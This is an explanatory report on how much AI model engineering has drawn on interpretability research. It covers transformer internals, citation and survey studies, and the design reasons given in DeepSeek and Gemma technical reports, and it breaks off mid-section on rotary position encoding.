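# How much mainstream AI model engineering has drawn on interpretability findings

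## What would count as drawing on interpretability

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks work inside. Engineers decide how a network learns, but its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts automatically, and nobody knows beforehand what those numbers will do. Interpretability researchers examine them, along with the values the network computes as it runs, to find out how a model represents facts, carries out tasks or goes wrong. Much of this work is motivated by safety. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as evaluating, predicting and controlling what models do.

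Model engineers, as distinct from interpretability researchers, choose a model's architecture, training recipe and data, and compress finished models so that they cost less to run. People disagree about how much these engineers have drawn on interpretability findings.

Some people in AI safety fear that their research could speed up AI development, because understanding models better makes it easier to build stronger ones, and they disagree about how much of it to publish. Others complain that interpretability changes nothing in practice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) states that developers still generally train, monitor and debug their systems with techniques that do not rely on understanding the inner workings, but adds that such understanding could lead to more efficient architectures. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez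 et al., 2026) reports "mounting concern" about the lack of practical impact, and also cites writers who regard performance gains from interpretability as a "dual use" problem. The two views can coexist partly because the fear is largely about what interpretability could do, while the complaint is about what it has done. People also differ on what counts as interpretability and what counts as using it.

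### Inside a transformer

Most of the relevant findings concern the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens; *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens them to routers. A feed-forward network, or MLP, then processes each token's vector separately.

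The attention heads and the feed-forward layer each add their output to the vector rather than replacing it. If h is the vector entering a layer, the attention heads turn it into h′ = h + Attn(h), and the feed-forward layer turns that into h′ + MLP(h′), leaving out a rescaling step. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the starting vector plus the outputs of every head and feed-forward layer so far, so a researcher can isolate one component's contribution, or remove it and see what changes.

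An attention head computes three further vectors for each token. According to *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026), the query describes the information wanted at that position, the key describes what the token offers, and the value is the content it contributes. The head compares the current token's query with the key of every token available to it. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values. To avoid recomputing the keys and values of all the preceding text at each step, a model that writes one token at a time stores them in a key-value cache. The cache grows with the text, and many engineers work on shrinking it. For Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, 64,000 tokens take up 8.6 gigabytes, according to *ManifoldKV* (2026).

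Four findings about the insides of transformers come up repeatedly in the case histories.

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. For example, given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that such heads might account for most of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. The evidence was causal in small models and mainly correlational in large ones. Ordinary heads learn this mechanism during standard training, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, without anyone building it in.

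A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one and copies information about that token to the current position. An induction head in a later layer uses this information to find tokens that came right after earlier occurrences of the current token. Because the two heads must be in different layers, a one-layer model has no induction heads.

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives much attention though it carries little relevant content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the largest share of attention in 98% of heads. The usual explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant, so the surplus attention has to go to some token.

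An outlier feature is a dimension of a model's internal activations with values far larger than the rest. *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) found values up to 20 times larger than elsewhere, all in six dimensions of a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Setting those dimensions to zero raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 600 to 1,000%, while removing the same number of random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%.

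### Narrow and broad definitions

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, found that researchers use the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" very inconsistently. The strictest technical definition requires a study to explain a model's behaviour causally, at the level of its intermediate representations. This excludes tests that only compare inputs with outputs, and correlations between an activation and a topic. A looser technical definition includes any description of a model's activations or weights. People also use the phrase culturally, to mean any work from a particular community with roots in AI safety, or the whole field of interpretability.

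Recent surveys disagree on what counts. Barez and colleagues use a strict standard that requires both engagement with a model's internals and an intervention on them. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), a study of citations and opinions, includes any work that aims at a deeper understanding of the behaviour or inner workings of language systems.

The outlier features show how much depends on the choice. Dettmers and colleagues wanted to run large models with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which roughly halves the memory. The common method scales a whole block of numbers by its largest member, so a single huge value leaves only a few coarse steps for all the others. They examined the activations, saw that the huge values always fell in the same few dimensions, and designed a method that multiplies those dimensions in 16-bit precision and the remaining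 99.9% of values in 8-bit. They call the insights from their analysis "critical" to the method.

These engineers clearly drew on interpretability under the looser technical reading. They probably did under the strict reading too, since they intervened on the outliers and measured the damage, although they did not work out the full computation the outliers serve. Under the community reading they did not, because they did the analysis as part of a compression project that needed it. The case should count as evidence that looking inside models helps engineers, but it is weak evidence at best that safety-minded interpretability research speeds up capabilities, since the people who needed the finding produced it themselves.

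From here on, an interpretability finding means a result about how a trained network represents or computes something, obtained by examining its internals, regardless of who examined them. Studies that also count analysis of behaviour cover a wider field, so their figures will tend to overstate interpretability's influence.

### What would have happened otherwise

The definition of use matters as much as the definition of interpretability. Orgad and colleagues use a demanding definition, calling interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions toward a goal outside interpretability. Insights can be findings about how a model processes its input, explanations of its internal mechanisms, or methods that clarify its behaviour. Actions are decisions that people make in response to those insights and that "would not have been taken otherwise". They grade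 the work by concreteness, from a vague suggestion to an exact specification, and by validation, from an untested idea to a systematic evaluation of the results.

Engineering work draws on a finding only if engineers would otherwise have done something different, which excludes an engineer who reads a finding and then does what she had already planned. This test is very hard to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the finding. The best available evidence is indirect: whether other teams made the same change without the finding, how soon they did so, and whether engineers' routine searches would have covered it.

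"Not otherwise" can mean never or not yet. If it means never, almost every case would fail the test, because many well-funded teams in the field work on the same problems. Most of the researchers Mosbach and colleagues surveyed thought that progress in language technology would have been slower, but not impossible, without interpretability and analysis. Delay matters to a question about the speed of AI progress, so a finding's counterfactual contribution should include what would have come later without it as well as what would never have come.

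Orgad and colleagues, for example, credit induction heads with "directly influencing" the design of Mamba, an architecture that keeps a fixed-size memory as it processes text, whereas a transformer attends to every earlier token. In *Mamba* (2023), Albert Gu and Tri Dao cite the work on induction heads. They trained a two-layer model on an induction task with sequences of 256 tokens, then tested it on sequences of up to about a million. The paper therefore shows that they knew of the finding and used it to test their design. The test may have shaped the design, or they may have added it at the end, and the results alone don't show which.

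### A scale for the links

There is no way to know what engineers would have built without interpretability findings, so it is more workable to sort cases by the kind of link the documents support.

| Link | What happened | Usual trace |
|---|---|---|
| Insight first | An interpretability finding preceded an engineering change and was a stated reason for it | The finding has the earlier date, and a paper, draft or code log gives it as the reason |
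| Independent rediscovery | Engineers reached the same change by trial, search or another theory, without using the finding | Records of a search or of failed variants, or a derivation on other grounds; no citation |
| After-the-fact explanation | The change already worked, and interpretability later said why | Released code or a released model that predates the explanation |
| Background citation | Authors acknowledged earlier work without building on it | A reference in the introduction or the related-work section, on which nothing in the method depends |

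Claims that the insight came before the method deserve the most suspicion, even where everyone is honest. People write papers after the results are in, and a team that tried forty variants and kept one will naturally look for the reason it works. The team then tends to put that reason in the introduction, where it reads like the starting point. Authors also have some incentive to lead with an insight because, as Orgad and colleagues observe, practical demonstrations risk dismissal as "merely engineering". Early drafts and code logs are the best corrective because they preserve the order of events, but teams seldom publish them. Where one team did both the analysis and the engineering, as with the outlier features, publication dates don't show which came first, and a reader has only the team's word. For the outlier features, that word is easy to believe, because a method that treats a few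 dimensions separately presupposes that somebody noticed those dimensions.

With apparent independent rediscovery, the likely error is the opposite one of undercounting interpretability's influence. Engineers may have known about a finding they didn't cite, since ideas also spread through conversation, shared code and people who change jobs. Sharkey and colleagues also note that companies publish more selectively than universities do. A log of a systematic search is much better evidence of independent rediscovery than a missing citation, though an interpretability finding may still have suggested what to search over.

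An explanation is after the fact if it came later than the engineering change it explains, so the same finding can be after the fact for one change and not for another. The survey by Su and colleagues, which covers more than 210 studies of attention sinks, dates practical exploitation of sinks from 2023, mechanistic explanation from 2024, and systematic attempts to remove sinks by redesigning the model from 2025. The explanations came too late to inspire the earliest tricks, but the survey describes the redesigns as building on those explanations. Publication dates are only a rough guide to when people knew things, since a laboratory may use a trick, or understand it, long before saying so in public.

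When a paper cites interpretability work as background, it helps to ask whether the researchers could have arrived at the same method without that work. The tone of the citation is a poor guide to its importance. Researchers may mention only in passing a finding their method depended on, or cite work generously out of courtesy or to please a reviewer who wrote it.

### Use, benefit and adoption

Even when an interpretability finding is well documented as having come before an engineering change, the change may not have helped, or nobody outside the paper may have adopted it. For a finding to have sped up mainstream AI, engineers must have used it, the resulting change must have improved something, and the change must have reached models that many people use. Arguments about interpretability and capabilities often conflate these conditions, but each needs its own evidence.

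For the outlier features, both benefit and adoption are well documented. On a model with 13 billion parameters, the most common 8-bit method raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, while the method of Dettmers and colleagues left it at 12.45. They could measure this on finished models, but to judge a change in architecture or training, engineers have to run an ablation, in which they train a model with and without that one change and compare the results. An ablation can establish a benefit, but it doesn't show where the idea came from. The team also released its code and built the method into Hugging Face's Transformers library, which made it available for every model there that has linear layers, though this doesn't show how many people ran models that way.

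DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, contains a learned sink parameter, which can absorb surplus attention that would otherwise fall on a token. A response to attention sinks has therefore certainly reached a major model. Its effect is less clear, since *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token in such models can still receive substantial attention. The parameter's presence also does not show whether DeepSeek's engineers took the idea from a study of model internals, a problem they hit in training, or another company's design.

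## Citation counts and surveys of researchers

Case histories can't show how often interpretability findings influence models, so researchers have also counted citations and surveyed people in the field. Mosbach and colleagues did both in 2024, and theirs is still the main quantitative study of the subject. They tested the complaint that interpretability has little effect on how language models are designed and built, and their results suggest it is about half right. Researchers cite interpretability work widely and think well of it, but more than half of the most cited papers from other areas show no strong sign of building on it, and survey respondents considered it least important for engineering large language models.

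The team started from conference papers published between 2018 and 2023 and closed its survey in June 2024, so the study doesn't cover models or interpretability research from the past two and a half years.

### The citation graph

The team began with 9,248 papers from ACL and EMNLP, the two leading conferences on natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language). Since 2020 both conferences have had a submission track for "interpretability and analysis", which the team used to identify the relevant papers. The track contained 477 of the papers and grew faster than any other, from 90 papers in 2020 to 160 in 2023. It includes studies of models' behaviour as well as their internals.

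The team then used Semantic Scholar, the Allen Institute for AI's search engine for academic papers, to collect the papers that cited these 9,248 or were cited by them. The resulting graph contained 185,384 papers joined by 786,376 citations.

Most papers in the graph came from elsewhere and had no track label, so the team trained a classifier to predict the track from the title and abstract. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of true cases it finds), was a mediocre 0.61 out of 1, though many papers could plausibly belong to more than one track. The classifier did better at separating interpretability and analysis papers from the rest. It recognised 78.1% of the interpretability papers that survey respondents had named and correctly classified 87.8% of 556 papers that two of the authors had labelled by hand.

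The errors behind the second figure all run in one direction. On those 556 papers, precision was 1.0 and recall 0.42, so every paper the classifier labelled as interpretability was correctly labelled, but it missed more than half of the interpretability papers. Mosbach and colleagues argue that this makes their positive results conservative, which is fair for counts of citations to interpretability work. It weakens claims about papers outside interpretability, however, because some of those are misclassified. The reported error rates imply about 117 interpretability papers in a sample that was supposed to contain 50. Roughly one in eight of the 506 "outside" papers therefore belonged to the field in the annotators' judgement, and some of interpretability's apparent influence on other fields may be influence on other interpretability papers.

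The team compared citations across tracks using the citation success index, which is the probability that a random paper from one track has more citations than a random paper from another track in the same year. Total citations can mislead because a few famous papers may account for most of a field's count. An interpretability paper from 2023 had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a machine translation paper from the same year, where 50% would mean no difference.

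Only two tracks beat interpretability that year, ethics and large language models. Against large language models, the interpretability paper was cited more just 29.1% of the time. Interpretability's lead over other tracks also varied by year, and its 2021 papers had worse than even odds against nine of the 17 tracks with data. Small differences in citations may also have little to do with usefulness. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) compared the most and least cited tenths of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and found the most cited slightly easier to read on 12 of 15 measures.

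Among papers with official track labels, 37.1% of the 2,283 citations to interpretability papers came from other interpretability papers. The rest came from other tracks, which is about average for a track. Interpretability papers received 11.2% of the references in the large language models track, compared with 1.3% in sentiment analysis. The machine learning and efficient methods tracks also cited them more than most. These three tracks are the closest to model engineering, so the people most likely to use interpretability findings do at least read about them.

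Mosbach and colleagues also measured betweenness centrality, which is how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two other papers. Interpretability had the second-highest median of any track, behind large language models. Its papers often connect topics that would otherwise have little contact. But a paper can connect topics without leading anyone to change a model, for example if authors in many areas cite it as a convenient reference for what language models can and can't do.

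Semantic Scholar labels each citation as background, use of a method, or comparison of results. Other papers cite the leading interpretability papers mostly as background, less often for methods, and least often to compare results. The most cited papers overall receive mainly method citations, partly because they tend to introduce datasets and models, which people cite when they use them. Still, the background citations that leading interpretability papers mostly receive are the weakest kind of link.

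### Which papers build on interpretability

Two authors then sorted several groups of papers by theme, working from titles and abstracts. The study's abstract gives the number of papers as 556, while the body gives 585, which includes 29 papers that more than one survey respondent had named as an influence.

According to Semantic Scholar, at least one interpretability paper highly influenced 22 of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that such work acknowledges interpretability findings but is "likely not driven by them".

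That conclusion is reasonable for the 28 papers but stronger than the numbers support for the other 22, which are 44% of the group. The group is also a poor match for model engineering. It includes BART, a language model, and prefix-tuning, a lightweight way of adapting a model to a task, but also HotpotQA, a set of questions for testing systems. About a quarter of the papers introduce datasets, whose creators had little reason to consult interpretability research. A count restricted to architectures and training methods would be more useful, and it could either support or contradict the conclusion.

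Mosbach and colleagues examined 456 papers that were classed as outside interpretability but highly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over 33% of them (about 150) proposed new methods. Mosbach and colleagues call these "concrete counterexamples" to the claim that interpretability has no influence on modelling improvements.

They are counterexamples to the claim that interpretability never has such influence, but they are weak evidence of how much it has. Of the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, 32% also proposed a new method, so methods papers are about as common among papers that build on interpretability as among prominent papers generally. Some of the new methods in the first group improve in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from worked examples in its prompt, and cite a study of what those examples contribute. Others reduce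 bias and cite datasets that test models for stereotypes. Neither the study nor the datasets required looking inside a model, so they don't count as interpretability findings in the sense adopted earlier.

The headline result therefore depends heavily on the broad definition. Among the 50 most cited interpretability papers, 40% had analysis as a theme and 32% evaluation, while only 16% involved probing, which tests what information a model's internal activations contain. The papers they influenced often dealt with bias and reasoning, and less often with pre-training or architecture. The number of papers showing that findings about the insides of models have changed how engineers build them is probably considerably smaller than 150, though nobody has recounted the papers using this narrower definition.

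Orgad and colleagues make the study by Mosbach and colleagues sound more negative than it is. They summarise it as showing that interpretability's impact is "predominantly conceptual", with most citations not crediting changes to training, architecture or evaluation. Mosbach and colleagues did not measure whether citations credit such changes. They used labels for the purpose of citations and themes taken from abstracts, and neither records this. The summary is plausible because background citations are common, but it leaves out the papers with new methods, which the original study presented as evidence against the pessimists. Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva co-wrote both papers, so the difference looks like a shift of emphasis by people who were by then arguing that interpretability should become more practical.

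### What "highly influential" means

The results for the 50 and the 456 papers both depend on Semantic Scholar's label for "highly influential" citations. The method behind the label comes from *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015), which counts a citation as important if the new paper uses or extends the cited work, and as incidental if it only discusses it as related work or compares results with it. An expert labelled 465 citations from natural language processing papers on this basis and judged only 14.6% important.

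Valenzuela and colleagues trained a classifier to reproduce those judgements. The most useful features were how many times a paper mentions the cited work and in which sections, because a work mentioned repeatedly in the methods section probably matters more than one mentioned once under related work. The classifier also used whether the two papers share an author and whether the text around the citation contains phrases such as "we follow" or "we used". When the team set it to catch 90% of important citations, about 65% of the citations it flagged were important.

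Under this definition, "using" a work includes using its dataset, so a stereotype test can count as a strong influence on a method for reducing bias. The classifier also doesn't account for what researchers would have done without the cited work, so it can't separate a finding that suggested a method from one that explained the method afterward.

The label is also less accurate than its wide use might suggest. Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) checked it in *Crystal* against human judgements of 1,783 citations, about a third of which people had marked as influential. They compared it with their own system, which uses a language model to rank all of a paper's references against one another instead of judging each alone.

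| Way of deciding | Citations judged correctly | Flagged citations that were influential | Influential citations that were flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling every citation uninfluential | 67.1% | None flagged | 0% |
| Semantic Scholar's label | 70.6% | 58.0% | 53.2% |
| Crystal, using GPT-5.1 | 78.6% | 72.2% | 63.7% |

If the label's error rates held for the 456 papers, about 190 of them would not have built on interpretability, and the label would have missed around 230 others that did. The total would be nearly right even though the list of papers was badly wrong. This estimate is rough, because Collison and colleagues tested single citations from a different mix of papers. But it suggests that the label is more reliable for counting the papers that drew on interpretability than for identifying them, and the themes that Mosbach and colleagues found depend on which papers were identified.

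### Why citations both overstate and understate use

Plain citation counts overstate use, because authors cite many works that did not influence them. *Citation counts reinforce the influence of highly cited papers* (2022), an article on a London School of Economics blog, reports that authors said more than half of about 17,000 sampled references had little or no influence on them. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of citation studies, describes several that used stricter definitions and found that less than 15% of citations were influential.

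Cit-based counts also miss much of what influences research. MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010), in *Problems of citation analysis*, studied articles in biogeography and found that most of what had influenced them went uncited. Some of the most successful ideas are especially likely to go uncited, because people stop giving a reference once everybody knows the idea. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024), in *Hidden citations obscure true impact in science*, searched the full text of papers for discoveries that authors credited in words without citing the original publication. For influential discoveries, these hidden citations outnumbered the ordinary ones.

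Interpretability has probably lost some credit because its terms have become common knowledge. Engineers now routinely talk about the "residual stream", and few of them need to look up the paper that popularised the term. Using a term isn't the same as using a finding, but a shared way of picturing a model could affect which changes people think of trying, and a citation count would not measure that. It would also miss anything an engineer applies inside a company that doesn't publish its methods. Semantic Scholar's label also misses some influential citations, according to the help page *What are Highly Influential Citations?*, because it needs the full text of the citing paper, which isn't always available.

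These errors don't cancel predictably. Citations made out of politeness inflate the counts of every subfield that receives them, while missing citations mostly affect ideas that became common knowledge and work done in private. Missing citations are a serious problem for model engineering because companies do much of it in private.

### Papers and posts outside the graph

Mosbach and colleagues also point out a gap in their citation graph, which they built outward from ACL and EMNLP papers. They did not start from NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the main general machine learning conferences, or from the online forums and company blogs where researchers publish much of the work on models' internal mechanisms, such as LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Anthropic's blog. Work from these sources could enter the graph only through a citation link to an ACL or EMNLP paper. The survey partly made up for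 this, because respondents could name papers and posts from anywhere.

Formal databases would not supply the missing data. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a search of Web of Science, a large commercial citation database, for work on mechanistic interpretability and machine learning. The search found only 23 publications for 2024, and most of its results were about mechanisms in medicine, such as the growth of brain tumours.

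The three machine learning conferences alone accept far more than that. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, identified 617 papers on interpretability and explainability from two recent editions of each. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each paper and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about its claims. About a fifth of the papers, well over a hundred, were mainly about mechanistic interpretability. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88%. Because the sample was so small, the true rate of agreement could be from about 70% to 96%, so the survey's percentages are approximate.

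According to this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, and 76% claimed to show some concrete practical benefit, such as debugging a model, improving its performance or finding a misleading correlation that it relied on. Only 11% tested their explanations on real users. The 76% figure doesn't measure adoption, so it is consistent with Moshkovitz and colleagues' argument in the same paper that explanations rarely influence real workflows. A researcher can truthfully report that an interpretability method improved a model in an experiment, even if nobody else adopts the method.

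In a similar study of natural language processing, *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart (2025) used a language model to characterise thousands of papers from the past decade across several research fields. They found that researchers outside natural language processing rarely use explanations of a model's internal components. The study covers which kinds of explanation different fields use, so it doesn't show whether model developers act on them.

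No citation study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have traced the influence of interpretability work published at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR or on laboratory blogs. These venues publish much of the research on model internals and much of the research on architectures and training, so the most relevant part of the literature remains unmeasured. The link between the two kinds of research could be stronger there than at ACL and EMNLP, or weaker if engineers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR rely more on benchmark results and less on analysis.

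### What researchers believe

Surveys can reveal influence that leaves no citation, if people notice it and remember it. Mosbach and colleagues collected 138 responses between March and June 2024, advertising on social media, on mailing lists and through their own contacts. Of the respondents, 61% did not work on interpretability or analysis.

Of the 138 respondents, 133 considered the field important. The most common reason was understanding what models can and can't do (90%), and half chose improving model capabilities. Among people outside the field, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed how they thought about models' abilities and limits. The median person outside the field used its concepts "sometimes" in daily work. Only nine respondents reported no influence.

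This survey also produced the judgment that progress over the previous five years would have been slower, but not impossible, without interpretability and analysis. Respondents rated "slower" and "impossible" separately on a five-point scale. The team deliberately left "progress" undefined, so some respondents may have been thinking of benchmark scores and others of fairness.

Respondents who worked on interpretability, those who read more of it than of other topics, and those who often used its concepts all rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these people may have better-calibrated views, or that they may be thinking of the average paper while outsiders think only of the famous ones. Both could be true. People usually have reason to promote their own field, so the lower rating deserves some weight.

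Respondents rated the importance of interpretability for five areas, and engineering for large language models came last. For engineering, 31% chose "not important" and 47% "somewhat important", leaving about a fifth for "very important". By comparison, 72% considered interpretability very important for work on bias and misuse, and 63% for work on reasoning and factual accuracy. This agrees with the study's citation analysis, in which the influenced papers were often about bias and reasoning and less often about architecture.

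Respondents could also write what they felt was missing. A quarter of those who answered wanted a more unified picture of how models work. The next most common complaints were that the research wasn't useful in practice, didn't improve models and didn't lead to action. Respondents who had no use for the research themselves often said that good models need only scale and performance, and that interpretability helps people understand models but not build them.

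The survey's biggest weakness is that few engineers answered it. Doctoral students made up 41% of respondents. Twenty-seven respondents were industry researchers, some of whom may well train models, but only one respondent identified as a practitioner, and only ten worked on making language models cheaper to run. The survey therefore shows what academic researchers think engineers gain from interpretability. It can't establish whether engineers know of uses that academics never see or would confirm that there are hardly any.

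### People who use explanations in their work

Other surveys have asked people about their own use of explanation methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues received 43 responses and focused on the 34 from people who had applied such methods to an existing model. The other nine had used only models simple enough to understand directly. Respondents described a recent project and could give several answers to each question.

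Respondents' most common goals were to understand patterns in data and to increase trust, each named by 58.8%. Debugging or improving a model was a goal for 52.9%, and complying with regulations for 8.8%. Most said the method had helped, 44.1% significantly and 32.4% moderately. But 38.2% had trouble fitting explanations into their existing workflow, and 44.1% didn't know how to check whether an explanation was any good. Nearly a quarter had not checked whether their explanations were correct.

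The satisfaction and the difficulty can coexist, because someone can glance at an explanation, notice a problem in the data and fix it without making explanations a regular part of the job. Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from this kind of informal use. They also warn that people who had found explanations helpful may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

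The survey has limited value for judging how much engineers have drawn on interpretability findings. Only six of the 34 respondents (17.6%) worked in industry, and only four had used mechanistic interpretability. By far the most popular approach, used by 70.6%, was feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to a particular output. An engineer can use it to discover, for example, that a model classifies photographs by their backgrounds, and then fix the training data. This practical use doesn't require, and usually doesn't produce, a general finding about how networks work that could inform the next architecture.

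A study from before large language models dominated the field shows the same pattern. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from around thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanations and described what they hoped to get from them. One, whose model had 60 input variables, thought "maybe it's equally effective if I just have 5 features". The other thirty or so described how their organisations used explanations for models that assessed loans and insurance risks, moderated content or recognised smiles.

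Bhatt and colleagues found that in 2019 engineers were the usual audience for explanations, which they used to debug their own models or check them before release. Feature importance, another name for feature attribution, was the most common technique. In public debate at the time, though, the main argument for explanations was that the people affected by a decision deserved to know the reasons for it.

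The people Bhatt and colleagues interviewed used explanations of single predictions. None reported deploying what the paper calls global techniques, which are meant to explain a model as a whole, for instance by working out which concepts it has learned, although some studied them in research. A discovery such as induction heads is closer to the global kind, because it describes a mechanism that works across many inputs. The later survey found four users of mechanistic interpretability, but this doesn't establish a trend, because four respondents are too few and the two studies recruited very different people.

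## Reasons given in reports on released models

Very few of the people in those surveys build large language models. Companies that build them often publish a technical report with each open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download. In these reports, the engineers sometimes explain their design choices. Their explanations are more direct evidence of how decisions were made than citation counts are, although the engineers choose which reasons to publish.

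Cost is the usual reason given for design choices in three recent reports, DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). Findings about the insides of models are given as reasons only three times, and briefly. The sample covers two model families and is too small to estimate a rate for open models in general. It leaves out Qwen, gpt-oss, Nemotron, OLMo, GLM and Kimi K3, which is from the Chinese company Moonshot. *22,580*, an explainer from Baseten, a company that runs models for customers, describes K3's design in detail, but the reasons in it are the blogger's and may not be Moonshot's.

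### Eighteen changes and their reasons

The table lists the main ways these models differ from the standard transformer. A bare statement that models trained better with a change counts as a training comparison. Some changes have two reasons. The table omits mixture-of-experts layers, which hold many small feed-forward networks and use only a few for each token, because DeepSeek carried them over from earlier models.

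| Report | Change | Reason given | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Attention over compressed blocks of tokens | Ordinary attention costs too much on long texts | Cost |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Several parallel residual streams, with limits on mixing | Better performance; the limits prevent instability | Training comparison, stability |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Normalised queries and keys | Stops attention scores from exploding | Stability |
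| *DeepSeek-V4* | Learned sink parameter | Lets a head's attention add up to less than one; cites work on attention sinks | Finding about internals |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Position information in only 64 dimensions of each vector | None for the limit | None |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Muon, a newer rule for updating parameters | Faster and more stable training | Training comparison, stability |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Upper layers take keys and values from the middle of the network | Nearly halves the work of reading a prompt | Cost |
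| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Layers share one key-value cache | Less memory | Cost |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | 4-bit numbers in the cache | Less memory | Cost |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Simpler mixing of the residual streams | Less data to move | Cost |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Approximate rebuilding of the cache for recent tokens | Less computing; information travels less far than theory allows | Cost, finding about internals |
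| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Separate Muon updates for each attention head | Heads differ from one another; better results | Finding about internals, training comparison |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Engram, a lookup memory | Stronger capabilities | Training comparison |
| *Gemma 4 Technical Report* | Most layers attend only to nearby tokens | Less memory | Cost |
| *Gemma 4 Technical Report* | Keys double as values in some layers | Less memory | Cost |
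| *Gemma 4 Technical Report* | Position information in a quarter of each vector, in some layers | Less memory | Cost |
| *Gemma 4 Technical Report* | No separate image and audio encoders in one model | Simpler use of memory | Cost |
| *Gemma 4 Technical Report* | Normalised queries and keys | None | None |

The reports give cost as a reason for ten of the 18 changes, a training comparison for four, stability for three, and a finding about internals for three. They give no reason for two. Someone else might divide up the designs differently, but cost would still be the most common reason by a wide margin.

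Most of these savings are in the key-value cache. DeepSeek expects its models to work as agents, which read long inputs and keep adding to them. At a million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs a tenth as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2. The part of V4.1-Flash's cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model. Engineers can calculate savings like these before training a model, and then only need to check that quality holds up.

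The stability arguments don't depend on interpretability either, since they are linear algebra. DeepSeek's parallel residual streams follow the rule X′ = BX + C·F(AX), where X holds the streams, F is the layer, and A, B and C are small mixing matrices. If B enlarges the signal even slightly, the growth compounds from layer to layer, and DeepSeek found that training often became unstable. Its engineers therefore require B to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each add up to one. Neither a matrix of this kind nor a product of many such matrices can enlarge the signal.

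### Where findings about internals appear

DeepSeek cites earlier work on attention sinks for the sink parameter and describes what the parameter does, but does not say how much it helped. It explains its modification of Muon more fully. Muon normally treats the query weights of all heads in a layer as one matrix, but researchers had found that heads differ considerably, so DeepSeek updates each head's weights separately. Its engineers saw better results and note that the teams behind GLM 5 and Kimi K3 did too.

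One of the three is a shortcut that DeepSeek calls bounded replay. Every layer of V4.1-Flash has a form of attention that covers only the latest 128 tokens. Information can still travel further, because each layer reads vectors that already contain information from earlier tokens. Over the 20 upper layers, it could in theory travel 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens. To rebuild the cache for this attention exactly, the system would have to reprocess the last 2,560 tokens, which is a lot of computation when a user adds one short message to a long conversation. DeepSeek cites earlier research showing that information travels a much shorter distance in practice. Its engineers say this finding motivated them to reprocess only the last 128 tokens, and they report a negligible loss of quality.

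DeepSeek wanted to skip the work to save resources, and the finding suggested that it could do so without hurting quality. A count of stated reasons probably misses many findings that gave teams this kind of assurance, because once a team has written that a change saves memory, readers don't need to know why the team expected quality to hold up.

Engineers also inspect their models in ways that few people would call interpretability. When DeepSeek moved the main cache to 4-bit numbers, it left out a scaling factor that the usual format includes to cover very large values. Each cached vector has 512 numbers, and normalisation limits its length to about √512, or 22.6, so no single number can be larger than that. The largest value the engineers saw in training was around 10, and their format can represent values up to 2,688. This check reveals very little about how the model works, but it is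 similar to the inspection that led Dettmers and colleagues to treat outlier features separately, although DeepSeek's engineers found nothing that needed special treatment.

### Partial rotation in Gemma 4

Gemma 4 is the clearest example of a study of model internals influencing a released model. The study concerns rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many language models use to represent word order. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a two-dimensional arrow, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. When an attention head compares a query at position i with a key at position j, the combined rotation depends only on the distance j − i. Each pair rotates at a different speed, ranging in the standard version from one radian (about 57 degrees) per token to about a ten-thousandth of that.

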